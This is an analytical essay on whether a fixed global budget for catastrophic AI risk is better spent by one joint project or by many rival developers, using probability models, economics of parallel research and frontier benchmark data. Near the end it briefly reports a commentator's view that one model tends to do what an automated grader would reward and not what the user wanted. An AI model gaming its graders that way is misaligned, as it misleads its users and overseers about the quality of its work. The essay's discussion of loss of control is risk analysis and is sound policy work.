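# One Joint AI Project or Many Developers: How Best to Spend a Fixed Catastrophic Risk Budget

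## What a global AI risk budget is, and the two ways to spend it

A global AI risk budget is the maximum total probability of an AI catastrophe that the world accepts over a stated period. It applies to frontier AI, the most capable systems at a given time. People could use these systems to kill on a very large scale, or could lose control of them. Developers cannot eliminate these dangers while they keep building. Under a budget, the world accepts some risk in exchange for the technology's benefits, and those who create the risk are jointly responsible for keeping the total within the limit.

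In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon supported him. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Pacing limits speed, which its supporters hope will also limit risk. A risk budget limits risk directly, but it leaves open whether one project should spend the budget on everybody's behalf or rival developers should each get a share.

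### What a budget has to specify

A usable budget states which harms count, over what period, at what probability, and who does the measuring.

What a risk budget permits depends on which harms it counts. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), an economic model of AI development, counts only an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Other definitions set a much lower bar. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defined a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that kills or seriously hurts more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. He and his co-authors chose those thresholds because certain frontier AI laws use some of the same ones. A 10 percent ceiling on the chance of an event that size is a very different policy from a 10 percent ceiling on the chance of permanent loss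 of control. For a global budget, catastrophe means loss of control, misuse with mass casualties and, if the budget counts it, an illegitimate seizure of power.

The period matters because risk accumulates. Modellers describe this with a hazard rate, the probability that a catastrophe strikes in a given month if none has struck before. Adding up the monthly rates gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe within the period is 1 − e^(−H). *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* uses the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month. After a year, H is 0.12 and the probability is about 11 percent. At the same rate, H reaches 1.2 after ten years, a probability of about 70 percent. A ceiling of 10 percent over ten years allows an average hazard of less than a tenth of a percent a month.

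A risk budget needs a start date, an end date, and a rule that surviving a risk does not renew the allowance in between. In the discussion of *Risk Contracts*, an online proposal for rationing risk, one critic objected that a risk budget replenishes, since someone who takes a small risk on Friday and comes home unharmed still has the whole allowance on Saturday. The critic is right that a danger already survived no longer threatens anyone. But a limit that resets after every safe year does not cap the total risk over a decade. Taking a 10 percent risk every year gives about a 65 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years.

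Established industries work with very small probabilities. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or once in 114,155 plane years (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*). Under the British nuclear rule, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). Models of AI risk use much larger probabilities. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, takes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That number is a judgement within a scenario, and Gan treats it as the upper end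 of a range that starts at 25 percent.

The aviation and nuclear limits also differ from a global AI budget because they are rates. An airline industry that flies twice as many hours may have twice as many failures and still comply, and a country that builds more reactors accepts more nuclear risk in total. A global AI budget fixes the total risk, so if another developer enters, the existing ones have to give up part of their share.

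Somebody must then estimate how much risk each activity adds. According to CFG's policy report *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, government agencies commonly define acceptable risk in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, and developers must show that their products are suitably safe. The AI Futures Project's example follows that pattern. Outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, which lowers the probability of catastrophe in the scenario from 75 to about 40 percent. For a single project, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint.

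Measurement is the weakest part of any such scheme. Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned project page, compares the idea to carbon budgeting, in which governments set a global limit and then divide it among countries, sectors and companies. It concedes that carbon accounting works because emissions are physical and measurable, and that exposure to AI is much harder to measure objectively. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is more sceptical and calls for close scrutiny of the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise claims about catastrophe.

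These doubts are a reason not to take any single figure literally, but they matter less when comparing two ways of spending the budget. If assessors underestimate every risk by half, one project and many developers would both exceed the budget, and their ranking would stay the same. The ranking could change if the error were larger for one side, for instance because assessors could observe a single project much better than a dozen rival firms.

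### From one developer's budget to the world's

The word "budget" is already used in AI risk management, but for a single company. Campos and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation SaferAI, start from a risk tolerance, which is a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, preferably expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. They treat this tolerance as a budget that the developer may spend across capabilities. A company that wants better coding models takes on more risk of AI-enabled cyberattack, so it allots more of its budget to cyber misuse and has less for everything else.

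Campos and colleagues make use of the budget observable by pairing a threshold for a measurable sign of risk with one for a measurable safeguard. In their fictional example, once a model scores 60 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the developer must maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1 percent. A developer that cannot reach the required safeguard pauses development. Campos and colleagues acknowledge that such quantitative links are hard to establish with current methods.

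*CENTRY* (2026) formalizes a similar idea for a single AI system. The maximum allowable risks from data, hardware and models add up to a total, B = B(D) + B(H) + B(M), and the system's actual risk R must satisfy R ≤ B. A global budget uses the same inequality, but the allowances go to developers, and B is the risk the whole world accepts. How the developers' risks combine, however, depends on whether the same failures would affect them all.

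Company risk limits cannot cap global risk by themselves. If ten developers each kept to a limit of 1 percent a year and their failures were independent, together they could still expose the world to a risk of nearly 10 percent a year. Restraint by one party does not cap the total either. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries that each advance their own AI frontier. It counts each country's hazard only until one of them causes a catastrophe, so the two contributions add up to the global probability. In one scenario that probability is 57 percent, with 24 points from the leading country and 33 from the follower. In another comparison, the follower's contribution rises from 13 points to 47 when the leader alone accepts a risk ceiling. These percentages are model outputs that depend on assumed inputs, but the method shows how a global total could be attributed to several parties.

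No global AI risk budget exists. The nearest thing to a common commitment is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to four layers of safety controls and audits, but Gan notes that it sets no penalties and does not address how fast they develop AI.

Developers' own safety policies do not contain the information needed to calculate a global risk budget. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. On defining a risk tolerance, all but three scored below 10 percent; Meta scored 22 percent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13. None of the twelve states its tolerance as severity times probability, though some specify one of the two. OpenAI, for example, counts harm as severe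 when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars, but does not make clear what probability of such harm it would accept.

There are reasons to discount the scores somewhat. Stelling and colleagues, also at SaferAI, took their criteria from SaferAI's own framework, which they call an aspirational benchmark. They graded companies' documents rather than their conduct, so a company with careful but unpublished practices would score badly. They also assessed an Anthropic policy that the company replaced in February 2026. The finding that probabilities are missing is less open to dispute than the scores. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that companies' frameworks sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, and recommended that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds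 with quantitative ones tied to risk.

Many developers rely instead on marginal risk, the difference that a model makes relative to some baseline. The baseline may be human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model or a competitor's. For example, clauses in the OpenAI and Anthropic policies that Stelling and colleagues read allow each company to judge its safeguards in part by what competitors do. Ziosi and colleagues, writing in April 2026, warn that shifting baselines may enable a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which absolute risk rises across all developers without anyone detecting it. They list as an open problem how to conceptualise risk so that it stays comparable across the whole ecosystem and reflects how risk accumulates there.

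The online post *marginal risk is bs* makes a simpler objection. There are only three to ten frontier developers, so one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times lower than the total. If the total is unacceptable, a tenth of it is probably unacceptable too.

### One joint project or many developers

The world could give the whole budget to a joint project, meaning a single organisation that is sponsored by several states or firms and is the only one allowed to develop frontier AI. Or it could divide the budget among many developers, meaning several independent organisations that each run their own frontier programme. A developer that has used up its share stops, even if its rivals still have some of theirs left.

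The AI companies of 2026 do not fit that second description. They are independent, but they hold no shares of the risk budget, and nothing obliges any of them to stop when the risk it imposes on the rest of the world reaches a limit. Comparing an ideal joint project with today's competition would decide the question in advance. A fair comparison gives both structures a binding risk limit, which somebody measures and enforces so that nobody can exceed it to move faster. The joint project needs enforcement as much as the competing developers do, both to keep outsiders away from the frontier and to keep the project itself within the total budget.

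The leading developers in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and the gaps between them are small. In November, AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz put Google's Gemini 4 Neon one point behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. At the end of that month, ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported that the best Chinese model, from Moonshot AI, was 22nd in a user-voted ranking. Supporters of a joint project hold that rivals each take the same dangerous steps, and that competition pushes them to do so carelessly. They argue that one project would take each step once and could pause without losing to anybody. Supporters of many developers reply that independent teams try more approaches and catch one another's mistakes. They add that with a single project, one flaw or theft would become a failure for everyone, and very few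 people would control the most advanced AI.

Disagreement about who should spend the budget can hide disagreement about how large it should be. People who would accept a 10 percent risk and people who would accept 0.1 percent may still agree on who should spend it, unless the budget is so small that dividing it would leave each developer too little for even one step forward. Those who want nobody to build more advanced AI until someone can show that it is safe are in effect setting the budget at zero, which leaves nothing to allocate. Government ownership is also a separate question, since private firms could own a joint project through a consortium, and some of the many developers could be state laboratories.

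Asking which structure is safest is also a different question, because it lets the total risk vary. In Gan's model, for example, three labs make the same advance in capability, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain, either by racing or under a common rule on how much computing power goes into research. Racing takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, while the common rule takes 69 months and carries about 4 percent. A risk budget instead holds the total risk fixed and compares how much capability each structure can reach within it.

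The unit of progress is a frontier generation, one step forward in the most advanced AI capability. In a hypothetical case, the world accepts a 10 percent risk of catastrophe over ten years. A joint project adds about 2 percentage points of risk per generation and completes five, which uses the whole budget. A group of rival developers adds about 3 points per generation and completes two before running out of money, leaving 4 points unused. The rivals created less total risk, 6 percent against 10, but made less progress per point of risk. Even if they had used the full budget, they would have completed only three generations.

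## How risk adds up when several developers do the same work

In the hypothetical case with a 10 percent budget, each generation added 3 points of risk with rival developers and 2 with the joint project. Carelessness could explain such a gap, but it can also arise when rivals are just as careful as a joint project, because several of them may take the same dangerous step, and any one of them could cause a catastrophe by taking it.

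Suppose that n developers each build the same frontier generation, and that each has a probability p of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that their failures are independent, so that one developer's failure makes another's neither more nor less likely. A single developer avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is therefore:

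1 − (1 − p)^n

When p is small, the combined risk is very close to n × p. Five developers with a risk of 0.2 percent each have a combined risk of 0.996 percent, while adding the five risks gives 1 percent. The difference comes from cases in which two or more developers would fail, which the sum counts more than once.

In *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, Klotz and Sylvester (2014) used this formula to estimate how likely a modified influenza virus is to escape through an infected laboratory worker. They took a rate of 0.2 percent per laboratory per year from a US government report, which had documented four undetected or unreported infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. For ten laboratories over ten years, they calculated an 18 percent chance of at least one escape, slightly below the plain sum of 20 percent. In their worst case of 2.4 percent per laboratory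 per year, the chance rises to 91 percent, while the plain sum reaches 240 percent, which is impossible for a probability.

The exponent in their calculation is the number of laboratories multiplied by the number of years. One laboratory operating for a hundred years at the lower rate would also have an 18 percent chance of an escape. If the risks are independent, the total depends on how often anybody takes the risk, and the number of organisations has no effect of its own. Five AI developers who each did a different fifth of the work would create no more risk than one developer who did all of it. On this calculation, having many developers adds risk only to the extent that they repeat one another's dangerous work.

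The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. The rate of 2.4 percent comes from a US Department of Homeland Security assessment that put the chance of an escape from a planned laboratory in Kansas at more than 70 percent over fifty years. The department later lowered its fifty-year estimate to 0.11 percent. A National Research Council committee objected that the department had used overly optimistic rates of human error and mishandled the dependencies between failures.

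An escape also does not always lead to a catastrophe. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu had a 15.8 percent chance of at least one release into the community within five years, but only about a 2.5 percent chance of causing a pandemic. Assessors of AI risk would likewise have to estimate both how often accidents happen and how often they become catastrophes.

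### The urn argument and the reply from marginal risk

People who want fewer AI projects sometimes compare AI development to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is a possible AI system, and some of these systems would do what their developers intend while others would turn against people. Better safety research raises the proportion of good balls, but each extra project means another draw. On this view, the world should draw rarely, inspect every ball carefully, and use the good systems for safety research to lower the share of bad balls before anyone draws again. Racing would make matters worse, since hurried developers draw more often and from a worse urn, but the argument also applies to developers who don't hurry.

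The urn argument resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which several parties each decide whether to take a step that affects everyone, and the most optimistic of them takes it against the judgement of the rest. The curse depends on disagreement about the risk, but the urn argument would still apply if all the developers agreed that each draw carried a 5 percent risk, because it depends only on the draws being repeated.

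Much depends on whether one bad draw does more harm than a good draw can prevent. Those who use the urn argument think it does, because they expect attack to be easier than defence. People are easy to kill, and an AI system might gain control by threatening only a few of them. If attack is easier, a safe system that arrives three months before a dangerous one gives little protection.

Those who favour several projects think one responsible developer could make the others safer, either by finding a method of making AI safe that the rest could copy or by producing experimental evidence of danger strong enough to change how everyone works. They would rather have five projects, two of which have solved the safety problem, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. That preference makes most sense while AI systems are too weak to do irreversible damage, because other developers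 then have time to learn from a good example, and less sense once a single bad system could design weapons capable of ending civilisation.

A different reply accepts the image of the urn but holds that later draws add little danger. It uses an example with three developers, each of which has an independent 80 percent chance of building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Whoever gets there first decides the fate of the world, and 90 percent of such outcomes are disastrous. The probability of disaster with n developers is then 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n):

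| Developers | Chance that someone builds superintelligence | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer is as reckless as the first but adds only a twenty-fifth as much risk, because it matters only when the other two have failed to build superintelligence, which happens 4 percent of the time. In those cases it has a 72 percent chance of causing a disaster, so it adds 2.88 percentage points to the total risk.

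This arithmetic is correct, but it applies to a world where catastrophe is already almost certain. When each developer's risk is small, an additional developer adds nearly its full risk to the total, because the others have almost certainly not caused a catastrophe already. If three developers each have an independent 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the third adds 0.1992 percentage points, or 99.6 percent of what the first added. Any world that keeps to a risk budget of a few percent is in this low-risk situation.

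A low chance of disaster is not enough to defeat the reply, however, because the example also assumes that the first superintelligence determines the outcome for everyone. If only 1 percent of outcomes were disastrous instead of 90 percent, one developer would bring a risk of 0.8 percent, two 0.96 percent and three 0.992 percent. The third would add just 0.032 percentage points, still a twenty-fifth of the first developer's contribution. So the number of developers matters much less if the first success protects the world from everybody who comes later. A superintelligence that could stop its rivals might provide that protection, but an ordinary frontier generation is unlikely to, since one company's safe model does nothing to keep another company's model from escaping control or helping a terrorist. For the steps that a risk budget would mostly cover, each developer adds nearly its full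 risk to the total, provided that the risks are independent.

### When independence hurts and when it helps

The developers' risks may well not be independent, because developers who train similar systems by similar methods may build in the same flaws. A generation's risk has two parts. The common risk comes from flaws that all the developers share, and the own risk is what each developer adds independently of the others. Five developers who each carry a 0.2 percent risk would together create a risk of 0.2 percent if all of it were common, and about 1 percent if none of it were.

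Engineers who assess nuclear plants and railways face a similar problem with pumps and brakes. In their simplest method, the beta-factor model, they attribute a fixed fraction of a component's failures to causes that would disable every component of the same kind, and treat the rest as independent. Common causes make a backup pump less useful, because whatever stops the first pump may stop the second as well. The effect is reversed for AI developers who can each cause a global catastrophe. If each developer's risk stays the same, a larger share of common causes makes their failures overlap more, which lowers the chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe.

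The economist Jack Hirshleifer drew a distinction in 1983 that helps to explain the difference. He studied public goods, which benefit everybody whether or not they contributed, and asked how individual contributions combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the possibilities with the defence of a city:

- Under total effort, the city has one wall, and its strength depends on the sum of everyone's work.
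- Under weakest link, the wall varies in height, and the city is only as safe as the lowest point.
- Under best shot, the city has several walls, and only the highest one matters.

In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply all three to AI. Developing common standards for safety assessment depends on total effort, because it takes contributions from many parties. Preventing unsafe development is a weakest-link problem, because an unsafe project anywhere could endanger everyone. A fundamental advance in safety, such as a better way to prove mathematically that a system behaves as specified, is a best-shot problem, because everyone could use it once somebody finds it.

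Independence between developers raises both the risk of catastrophe and the chance of solving safety problems. Suppose each of five developers has a 30 percent chance of solving an important safety problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7^5, or 83 percent. If they all try the same idea and succeed or fail together, it remains 30 percent. Independence therefore makes a solution almost three times as likely, but if each developer has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, it also raises the total risk from 0.2 to about 1 percent.

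Neither side of the debate can fairly assume that developers are independent only where this helps its argument. If developers are so alike that they share most of their flaws, they probably share many blind spots in safety research too, so five attempts at a solution are worth much less than five independent ones. Developers who differ enough to find different solutions also bring more risks of their own. Companies could train nearly identical models while their safety teams pursued very different ideas, but a case for many developers that relies on both shared flaws and wholly independent research would need evidence that this combination occurs.

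In the weakest-link case of Varian's model, a system becomes less reliable as more people take part, because the person who finds care most burdensome sets the level of care for everyone. If care is equally burdensome and equally beneficial for all participants, adding more of them does not change reliability in this model, whereas in the urn argument every extra draw adds another chance of a bad ball. A binding limit that held every developer to the same standard of care would therefore remove the problem of the least careful developer, but the risk from repeated draws would remain.

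Best-shot problems give people the strongest reason to let somebody else do the work. In Varian's model, only the participant with the most to gain relative to the cost makes an effort, and the others free-ride. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory with players who moved in sequence and found strong support for its prediction that free riding is least under weakest link and greatest under best shot. Five developers who would all benefit from the same safety breakthrough may therefore make fewer than five serious attempts at it. But companies also have private reasons to do safety research, such as customers who want reliable products, so they are unlikely to free-ride as completely as the model's participants.

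### A running example

A simple example can combine these effects. Its values are invented, and they are smaller than those in the earlier hypothetical case so that adding probabilities causes almost no error.

Suppose the world sets a catastrophic risk budget B of 1 percent over ten years, and a careful developer adds a risk r of 0.2 percent each time it builds a new generation of frontier AI. A joint project can then complete five generations before it has to stop. If five equally careful developers each build the same generation and their risks are independent, their combined risk is about 1 percent, which uses up the budget on a single generation.

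Now suppose that 0.15 points of each developer's 0.2 are common risk, c, and the other 0.05 points are own risk, s. The five developers incur the common risk once between them and the own risk five times:

0.15 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.40 percent

The budget now runs out halfway through the third generation. Because the five developers share three quarters of their risk, they add much less risk per generation than they would if their risks were independent, but still twice as much as the joint project.

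The result depends on both the number of developers and the common share of the risk. The table shows how many generations fit within the 1 percent risk budget when every developer builds every generation.

| Common share of the risk | 1 developer | 2 developers | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Half | 5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
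| Three quarters | 5 | 4 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| All | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If developers have three quarters of their risk in common, a risk budget that allows one developer five generations of AI allows two developers four and ten developers about one and a half. An argument against ten frontier programmes is therefore much weaker against two.

Common risk also makes it harder to track how much of the budget has been used. An assessor who counted 0.2 points for each of the five developers would conclude that the budget was gone after one generation, although the world had borne a risk of only 0.40 percent. Overestimating the overlap is more dangerous. An assessor who assumed that all the risk was common would count 0.2 points per generation and allow five generations. If the risks were in fact independent, the world would have borne a risk of nearly 5 percent, about five times what it had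 agreed to. Dividing a budget among developers therefore requires an estimate of how much their risks overlap, and there is good reason to be cautious when that estimate is uncertain.

### Minimum size and diminishing returns

The example assumes that every 0.2 points of risk yields one full generation of progress, whoever takes the risk. In practice, the progress gained per point of risk probably varies, and how it varies affects whether one joint project or many developers would make better use of the budget.

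A single project has an advantage when useful work requires a minimum amount of risk. If the world split the 1 percent budget equally among six developers, each would have about 0.17 points. If their risks were independent, none could develop a new generation that adds 0.2 points of risk without exceeding its share. They might still do useful research on older systems, but they would not advance the frontier. A joint project with the same total budget could complete all five of its generations. If developers could sell or pool their shares, one of them could gather enough to proceed, but development would then be partly concentrated again.

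Diminishing returns can favour dividing the risk budget among several developers. Suppose an organisation gets less out of each successive generation, perhaps because it keeps pursuing the ideas it had at the start. If its first generation is worth 1 unit of benefit and each later one is worth half the previous one, a joint project that completes five generations gets about 1.9 units. Five developers who each spent 0.2 points of the budget on a different line of work would each get the full value of a first generation, for a total of 5 units.

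The advantage of dividing the work among five developers disappears if they all build the same thing, because four copies of an advance add little to the original. It also depends on returns diminishing within each organisation. If the whole field is running out of valuable uses for more capable AI, five new organisations will face the same shortage. A joint project might get some of the benefit of division by running several teams with different ideas, though it is uncertain whether it would tolerate real disagreement among them.

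Later generations could easily be more dangerous than earlier ones, because more capable systems can do more damage. Suppose the risk doubles with each generation. The joint project would use 0.2 points of its risk budget on its first generation, 0.4 on its second, and the remaining 0.4 on half of its third, for a total of 2.5 generations. The five developers with 75 percent common risk would use 0.4 points on their first and the remaining 0.6 on three quarters of their second, for a total of 1.75. The joint project still gets further, but its lead is 0.75 generations, compared with 2.5 when every generation carries the same risk. When each generation is much more dangerous than the last, halving the risk of every generation allows little extra progress.

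### The general comparison

With a constant cost per generation, a general formula can cover the two structures. The joint project obtains:

(B − t) / (e × r)

The n developers obtain:

m × B / (k × (c + n × s))

B, r, c and s have the same meanings as in the example, and r equals c + s. The other four letters stand for effects that the example has so far left out. Later sections examine each of them:

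- m is the value of parallel attempts, meaning how much benefit n developers get from a generation compared with one developer.
- k is the factor by which racing raises the risk of each generation.
- e is the factor by which weaker outside checking raises the joint project's risk.
- t is the extra power-concentration risk of having only one project, which takes up part of the budget before any development begins.

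When m, k and e all equal 1 and t equals 0, the formulas give the same results as the example: five generations for the joint project and 2.5 for the five developers. The formulas apply only to small risk budgets because they add probabilities. They also assume that all n developers build every generation, which is the least favourable case for having many developers.

Rearranging the formulas shows what it would take to reverse the result. Many developers obtain more benefit from the budget when:

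m × e / k > (1 − t/B) × (c + n × s) / r

With the example's values and no power-concentration risk, the right-hand side equals 2. If racing and outside checking made no difference, five developers would be the better choice only if they got more than twice as much benefit from each generation as a single developer would. Racing would raise that requirement, and weaker checking of the joint project would lower it. A power-concentration risk of half a percentage point would halve it, because that risk would use up half the budget before the joint project built anything.

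## Duplicated frontier work and the value of parallel attempts

In the running example, five developers complete 2.5 generations on a budget that would let a joint project complete five. That comparison assumes m = 1, meaning that a generation is worth no more when five developers build it than when one does.

People who consider rival programmes wasteful argue that rivals build nearly the same capability at nearly the same time, that every repetition carries new risk, and that a repetition brings little new benefit because the world already has the capability. If all of this is true, dividing the risk budget means taking risks several times for the same capability. The argument fails if rivals are building different things, if a follower runs much less risk than the leader did, or if several attempts produce something better than one would.

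### How close the leading developers are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from more than 50 tests into a capabilities index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. Their median time at the top was about seven weeks. In Epoch's data for June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, a difference much smaller than the margin of error on either score.

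The seven-week figure somewhat exaggerates how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch counts any increase as a change of leader, even if it is within the margin of error or comes from the company already in the lead. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and its successor, OpenAI's o1, led for another 98, so the company stayed ahead for more than six months. *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, published by The Decoder, adds that new leaders now arrive faster but improve less on their predecessors.

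Other measures also show a crowded frontier. In July 2026, four companies launched leading models within eight days (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). Six developers then had a model above 50 points on Artificial Analysis' index, up from two in early June, and the top three models came from different developers and were within three points of each other. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65 points, but Zvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that it leads only at maximum effort and ties with its rivals at 62 one setting lower. On Epoch's index, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matches Fable 5.2.

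Developers further back are months behind. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, though Epoch AI found that the gap ranged from four to fourteen months. These gaps are short compared with a ten-year risk budget, although they matter a great deal to companies competing for customers. A developer who reaches the same capability seven months late has still repeated the work.

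However, models with similar overall scores can have different strengths. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* rated the two September 2026 models nearly equal on most tests, but Astra led by 65 percent to 53 on a test of scientific work, and Fable led by 65 to 57 on very hard academic questions. The largest gap was in robotics, where Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 percent and GPT-6 Astra 29.8 at controlling a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

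Rivals therefore duplicate most of one another's general capability and less of their specialised skill. All this evidence comes from a market without a risk budget, where repeating a rival's work costs a company only money. A developer with a small, fixed share of the world's risk might specialise rather than use that share to match a product customers can already buy. Total risk would then grow more slowly than the example assumes.

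### Whether a follower runs less risk than the leader

A follower can learn from the leader's experience. If millions of people have used a model for months without serious trouble, the follower knows that a system of roughly that capability can operate safely, and perhaps which safeguards worked. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model firms that delay their own release to learn from a rival's release.

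The leader can also make the world less vulnerable before the follower catches up. OpenAI restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved security customers, and in testing the model found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Once Firefox's developers repair those flaws, a later model with the same skill has fewer to exploit. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind closed models in cyber capability, so defenders have about half a year to repair flaws before anyone can download a comparable model.

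But that same open-weight model may bring a danger that the leader avoided. Nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, whereas a company that keeps its model closed can refuse suspicious customers or withdraw the model. The second developer then matches the leader's capability without its precautions, and an assessor who assumed that followers are always safer would underestimate how much of the risk budget that developer uses.

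Close rivals also have little time to learn from one another. The companies that launched within eight days of one another in July had already built their models when the first of the four came out. Even a seven-week lead is short compared with the months developers spend preparing a frontier model. Companies may also keep their most useful safety methods to themselves, because sharing them would help a competitor, and a developer that has fallen behind has a reason to be less careful.

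An assessor also cannot assume that equally capable models behave equally well, so each model needs its own safety evaluation. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 37.6 percent on the alignment part of the GDPx benchmark, compared with 9.3 percent for Fable 5.2. Much of the difference came from healthcare and insurance tasks, in which Astra asked for permission before acting and did not leak personal data. Zvi nevertheless considers Astra badly aligned, partly because it tends to do what an automated grader would reward rather than what the user wanted.

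Suppose that in the running example each of the four followers halves its own risk of 0.05 points by learning from the leader. Each generation then carries 0.30 points of risk instead of 0.40, and the five developers complete 3.3 generations within the budget. If the followers instead double their own risk by hurrying, each generation carries 0.60 points and the five developers complete 1.7.

Even if followers added no risk, the five developers would complete five generations, the same as the joint project. Learning from the leader can therefore at most remove the disadvantage of repetition. Repetition is an advantage of having many developers only if the repeated attempts produce something that a single attempt would not.

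### Too many entrants, or too few attempts

Two classic economics papers on duplicated research reach opposite conclusions. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modelled identical firms competing for one discovery. Each firm chooses how much to invest, success comes at a random time, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. More competitors bring the discovery sooner on average, but each firm ignores how its own investment lowers its rivals' chances of winning, so together the firms invest more than is best for society. When research becomes productive only above a certain scale, free entry also brings in too many firms.

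A simplified version shows why. Suppose a discovery is worth 100, an attempt costs 20, and each laboratory has an independent 50 percent chance of success. If several succeed, each is equally likely to win the prize.

| Laboratories | Benefit the last one adds for society | Expected prize for each laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 23.4 |
| 5 | 3.1 | 19.4 |

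Society does best with two laboratories, because a third would add only 12.5 in benefits and cost 20. A third and a fourth still enter because each expects to win more than it spends, but most of those expected winnings would otherwise have gone to another laboratory.

Loury's model fits AI only in part. It treats a second success as worthless, but customers benefit from having two good AI models with different strengths. It also assumes that the winner's prize equals the discovery's full value to society. If the public keeps much of the value of AI, companies might make too few attempts. But Loury's firms pay all their own costs, while AI developers impose part of their risk on everyone else, which gives them another reason to enter when they should not. A risk budget with binding shares would correct for that.

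In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), Richard Nelson argued that it can be cheaper to start several designs, learn from the first stages, and then drop all but the most promising. He had in mind projects such as military development, where planners have to choose between designs before they know which will work. Early estimates of cost and performance are unreliable, and people improve them mainly by doing some of the work. Running designs in parallel is worthwhile when the early stages cost little compared with the whole project and the designs differ enough for the choice to matter.

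Under a risk budget, parallel projects have to be judged by the danger they add as well as the money they spend. If most of the danger comes from training and releasing full-scale systems, people can limit it by comparing many ideas on small models and taking only the best one to full scale. Five developers who each finish a frontier system take the risk of that final stage five times, whereas Nelson would have cancelled four of the projects at that stage.

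### How much the best of several attempts is worth

The benefit of making several attempts depends on how much their results vary. Suppose the attempts are independent, the quality of each follows a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1), and the world can use the best result. The expected best result is then 0 for one attempt, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The second attempt adds 0.56 standard deviations, more than the 0.38 that the sixth through tenth add together.

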